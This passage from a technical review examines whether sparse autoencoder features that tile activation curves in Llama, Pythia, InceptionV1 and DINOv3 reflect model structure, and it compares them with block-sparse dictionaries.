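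Interventions show that the model also uses the curves. To steer Llama, Bhalla and colleagues divided each variable's range into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the activations in each and moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. For a prompt about a temperature, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly and in a sensible order. This steering used principal components, not SAE features, so it is evidence for the curve but not for any particular way of dividing it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single SAE features is often unreliable because it pushes activations off the curve.

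The evidence for the features themselves is weaker. The fields of Haiku's ten count features stayed about the same width in larger dictionaries. They should have narrowed if dictionary size controlled the tiling, as it does in the calculation for a circle. Gurnee and colleagues found some splitting in their dictionaries, but it separated features by line width rather than dividing the count more finely.

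Agreement between separate dictionaries on the fields' positions is less informative than agreement on their number. A circle's tiling can rotate freely, but a character count starts at 1, so its curve has an end. A feature at that end restricts where its neighbour can go, which restricts the next, so separate dictionaries could agree on positions that play no role in the model's computation. The reconstructed curve also has kinks near the features' directions, where the curve of actual activations seems to be smooth, which suggests that the features are a convenient approximation.

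### Untrained models and different seeds

If SAEs find meaningful-looking features in whatever they are given, they should also find them in a transformer that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose trained weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

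For 100 features from each SAE, one language model wrote an explanation of when the feature is active. A model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random versions, while those for the noise control were near chance. Trained and random versions differed more in the smaller models.

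Features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, in late layers as much as in early ones. So explanations of the random models' features could be just as accurate even though those features were much simpler.

Heap and colleagues' result undermines high explanation scores as evidence of learned computation, but they did not measure tuning curves or look for manifolds. A feature that responds only to a single token such as "17" does not overlap with features for nearby numbers, so random models might not show tiling. However, even random attention mixes information from earlier tokens, and the result could change gradually with position in a line of text. An SAE might then tile it. Bhalla and colleagues report no random-weights control for their year and temperature features, though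 one would be easy to add.

Researchers could isolate the SAE's contribution more directly by training the same type of SAE on artificial activations that follow the model's average curve, with the same noise and variation in strength but no preferred points. If the resulting features matched those from the real activations in number, width and position, the curve alone would explain the tiling. Any difference would suggest that the model has structure the curve leaves out.

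SAEs trained on the same model also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of them. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations were more consistent across starting weights than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses.

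If SAEs tile curves that have no preferred points, we would expect their individual features to differ from one SAE to another, because every rotation of the tiling is equally good. Consistent with this, Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions of individual features matched poorly across types of SAE, but the activations matched well on points from a given manifold. The match in activations is partly guaranteed, though, because SAEs that reconstruct the same points accurately must preserve the distances between them. The mismatch in directions could equally come from rare features that one SAE learns and another misses, rather than from tiling.

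### Dictionaries with blocks as units

If the tiling comes from using single directions as units, a dictionary with larger units should remove it. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced block-sparse featurizers, whose units are blocks of $b$ directions. Each block $g$ has a list of coordinates $z_g$, which may be negative, and a matrix of directions $D_g$. In two of the three versions, the method keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and reconstructs the activation as

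$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S}z_gD_g,$$

where $S$ is the set of blocks it has kept. Only the length of $z_g$ affects the choice, so the axes within a block have no special status.

On the plain circle, one block with two perpendicular directions reconstructs every point, with coordinates $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. This coordinate vector always has length 1, so the block responds equally at every angle. The method therefore finds a single feature with a flat tuning curve. An SAE found ten localized features in the same data, so the localized tuning on a circle depends entirely on the choice of unit.

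Fel and colleagues tested their three versions on sums of artificial manifolds. The best block for each manifold reconstructed its contribution with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an SAE. The SAE's low score is unsurprising because one direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle. It is fairer to compare blocks with groups of SAE features. Jerpelea and Ananthram did this on their own artificial data and found a smaller advantage, with scores of 0.77 for blocks and 0.65 for grouped features. The grouped features' score fell when shapes tended to occur together, but the blocks' score did not.

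Fel and colleagues then returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Both the neurons and the SAE features respond to narrow ranges of orientation, but a single block with 16 directions was active at all orientations and reconstructed the whole curve. They conclude that the many separate SAE features are an artefact of the method, not a property of the network.

That conclusion is reasonable for the SAE features, but it can't extend to the ten curve neurons, because their tuning doesn't depend on a dictionary. A layer's activations are the activations of its neurons, so a curve within that layer consists of their tuning curves. Fel and colleagues instead describe the neurons as reading from the curve.

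Their analysis of the block supports this view. As orientation goes once round the circle, some components of the block's output complete one cycle, and others complete two or three. To check that the faster components weren't noise, they compared the result with a plain orientation circle plus random noise. They did not compare it with a localized code. The last row of this table gives that comparison, for neurons whose response falls linearly from its peak to zero 45 degrees away.

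| Share of variance | One cycle | Two cycles | Three cycles | Four cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's own response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Reconstruction by the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Orientation circle plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Bump-shaped tuning curves 90° wide | 41.6% | 30.3% | 17.5% | 7.6% |

The network's own response is close to what neurons with bumps of this width would produce. The higher-frequency components are therefore real, as Fel and colleagues argue, but they don't require a separate periodic code, because a localized code also has them when it is described as a sum of waves.

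Fel and colleagues also asked which dictionary describes the activations of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, in the fewest bits. Blocks of two to four directions did best, and blocks allowed up to 16 directions used only about three on average. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to record which units are active. Choosing 32 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 300 bits, while choosing 96 active features out of 24,576 takes about 900. This count treats every combination of SAE features as equally likely. If features tile a curve, only neighbours are active together, and a description that used this fact would be shorter.

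Blocks introduce their own errors. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block dictionaries on the same artificial data and found that some shapes were split between two blocks in some runs but not others. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this. They compare the splitting with SAE tiling, but the two blocks usually represented nearly perpendicular components of the shape rather than different stretches of it. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. In the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were still spread over several blocks, so they had to remove many blocks at once to see an effect.

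A dictionary of blocks can join separate features into one, the opposite of the mistake in which a dictionary of directions divides one curve into many features. One three-dimensional block was observed to combine up to three unrelated straight-line features. A researcher who saw only that block might report a surface that the model doesn't have.

Other multi-dimensional methods make different assumptions. Fel and colleagues tested MFA, which treats each activation as coming from a single component instead of a sum of several, and it reached an R² of only 0.38. That assumption requires more units when an activation combines variables. For seven days and ten temperatures, a method that adds parts needs 17 units to cover the values, but one that assigns each activation to a single unit needs 70. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that MFA's R² rose to about 0.88 when its components could add. *Guided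 Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) keeps the block design but uses the objects in images to guide what the groups learn, so its units also depend on which objects the researcher chooses.

Nearly all of this work concerns artificial data or images. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language would be a poor match, just as SAEs are for manifolds, because it ignores structure such as word order. The character count would be a good first test, since researchers already know its curve, its ten features and the attention heads that use it. If a single block contained the whole curve, that would show that the residual stream can be described without the ten features. The attention heads would still have overlapping tuning curves, since those did not come from a dictionary.
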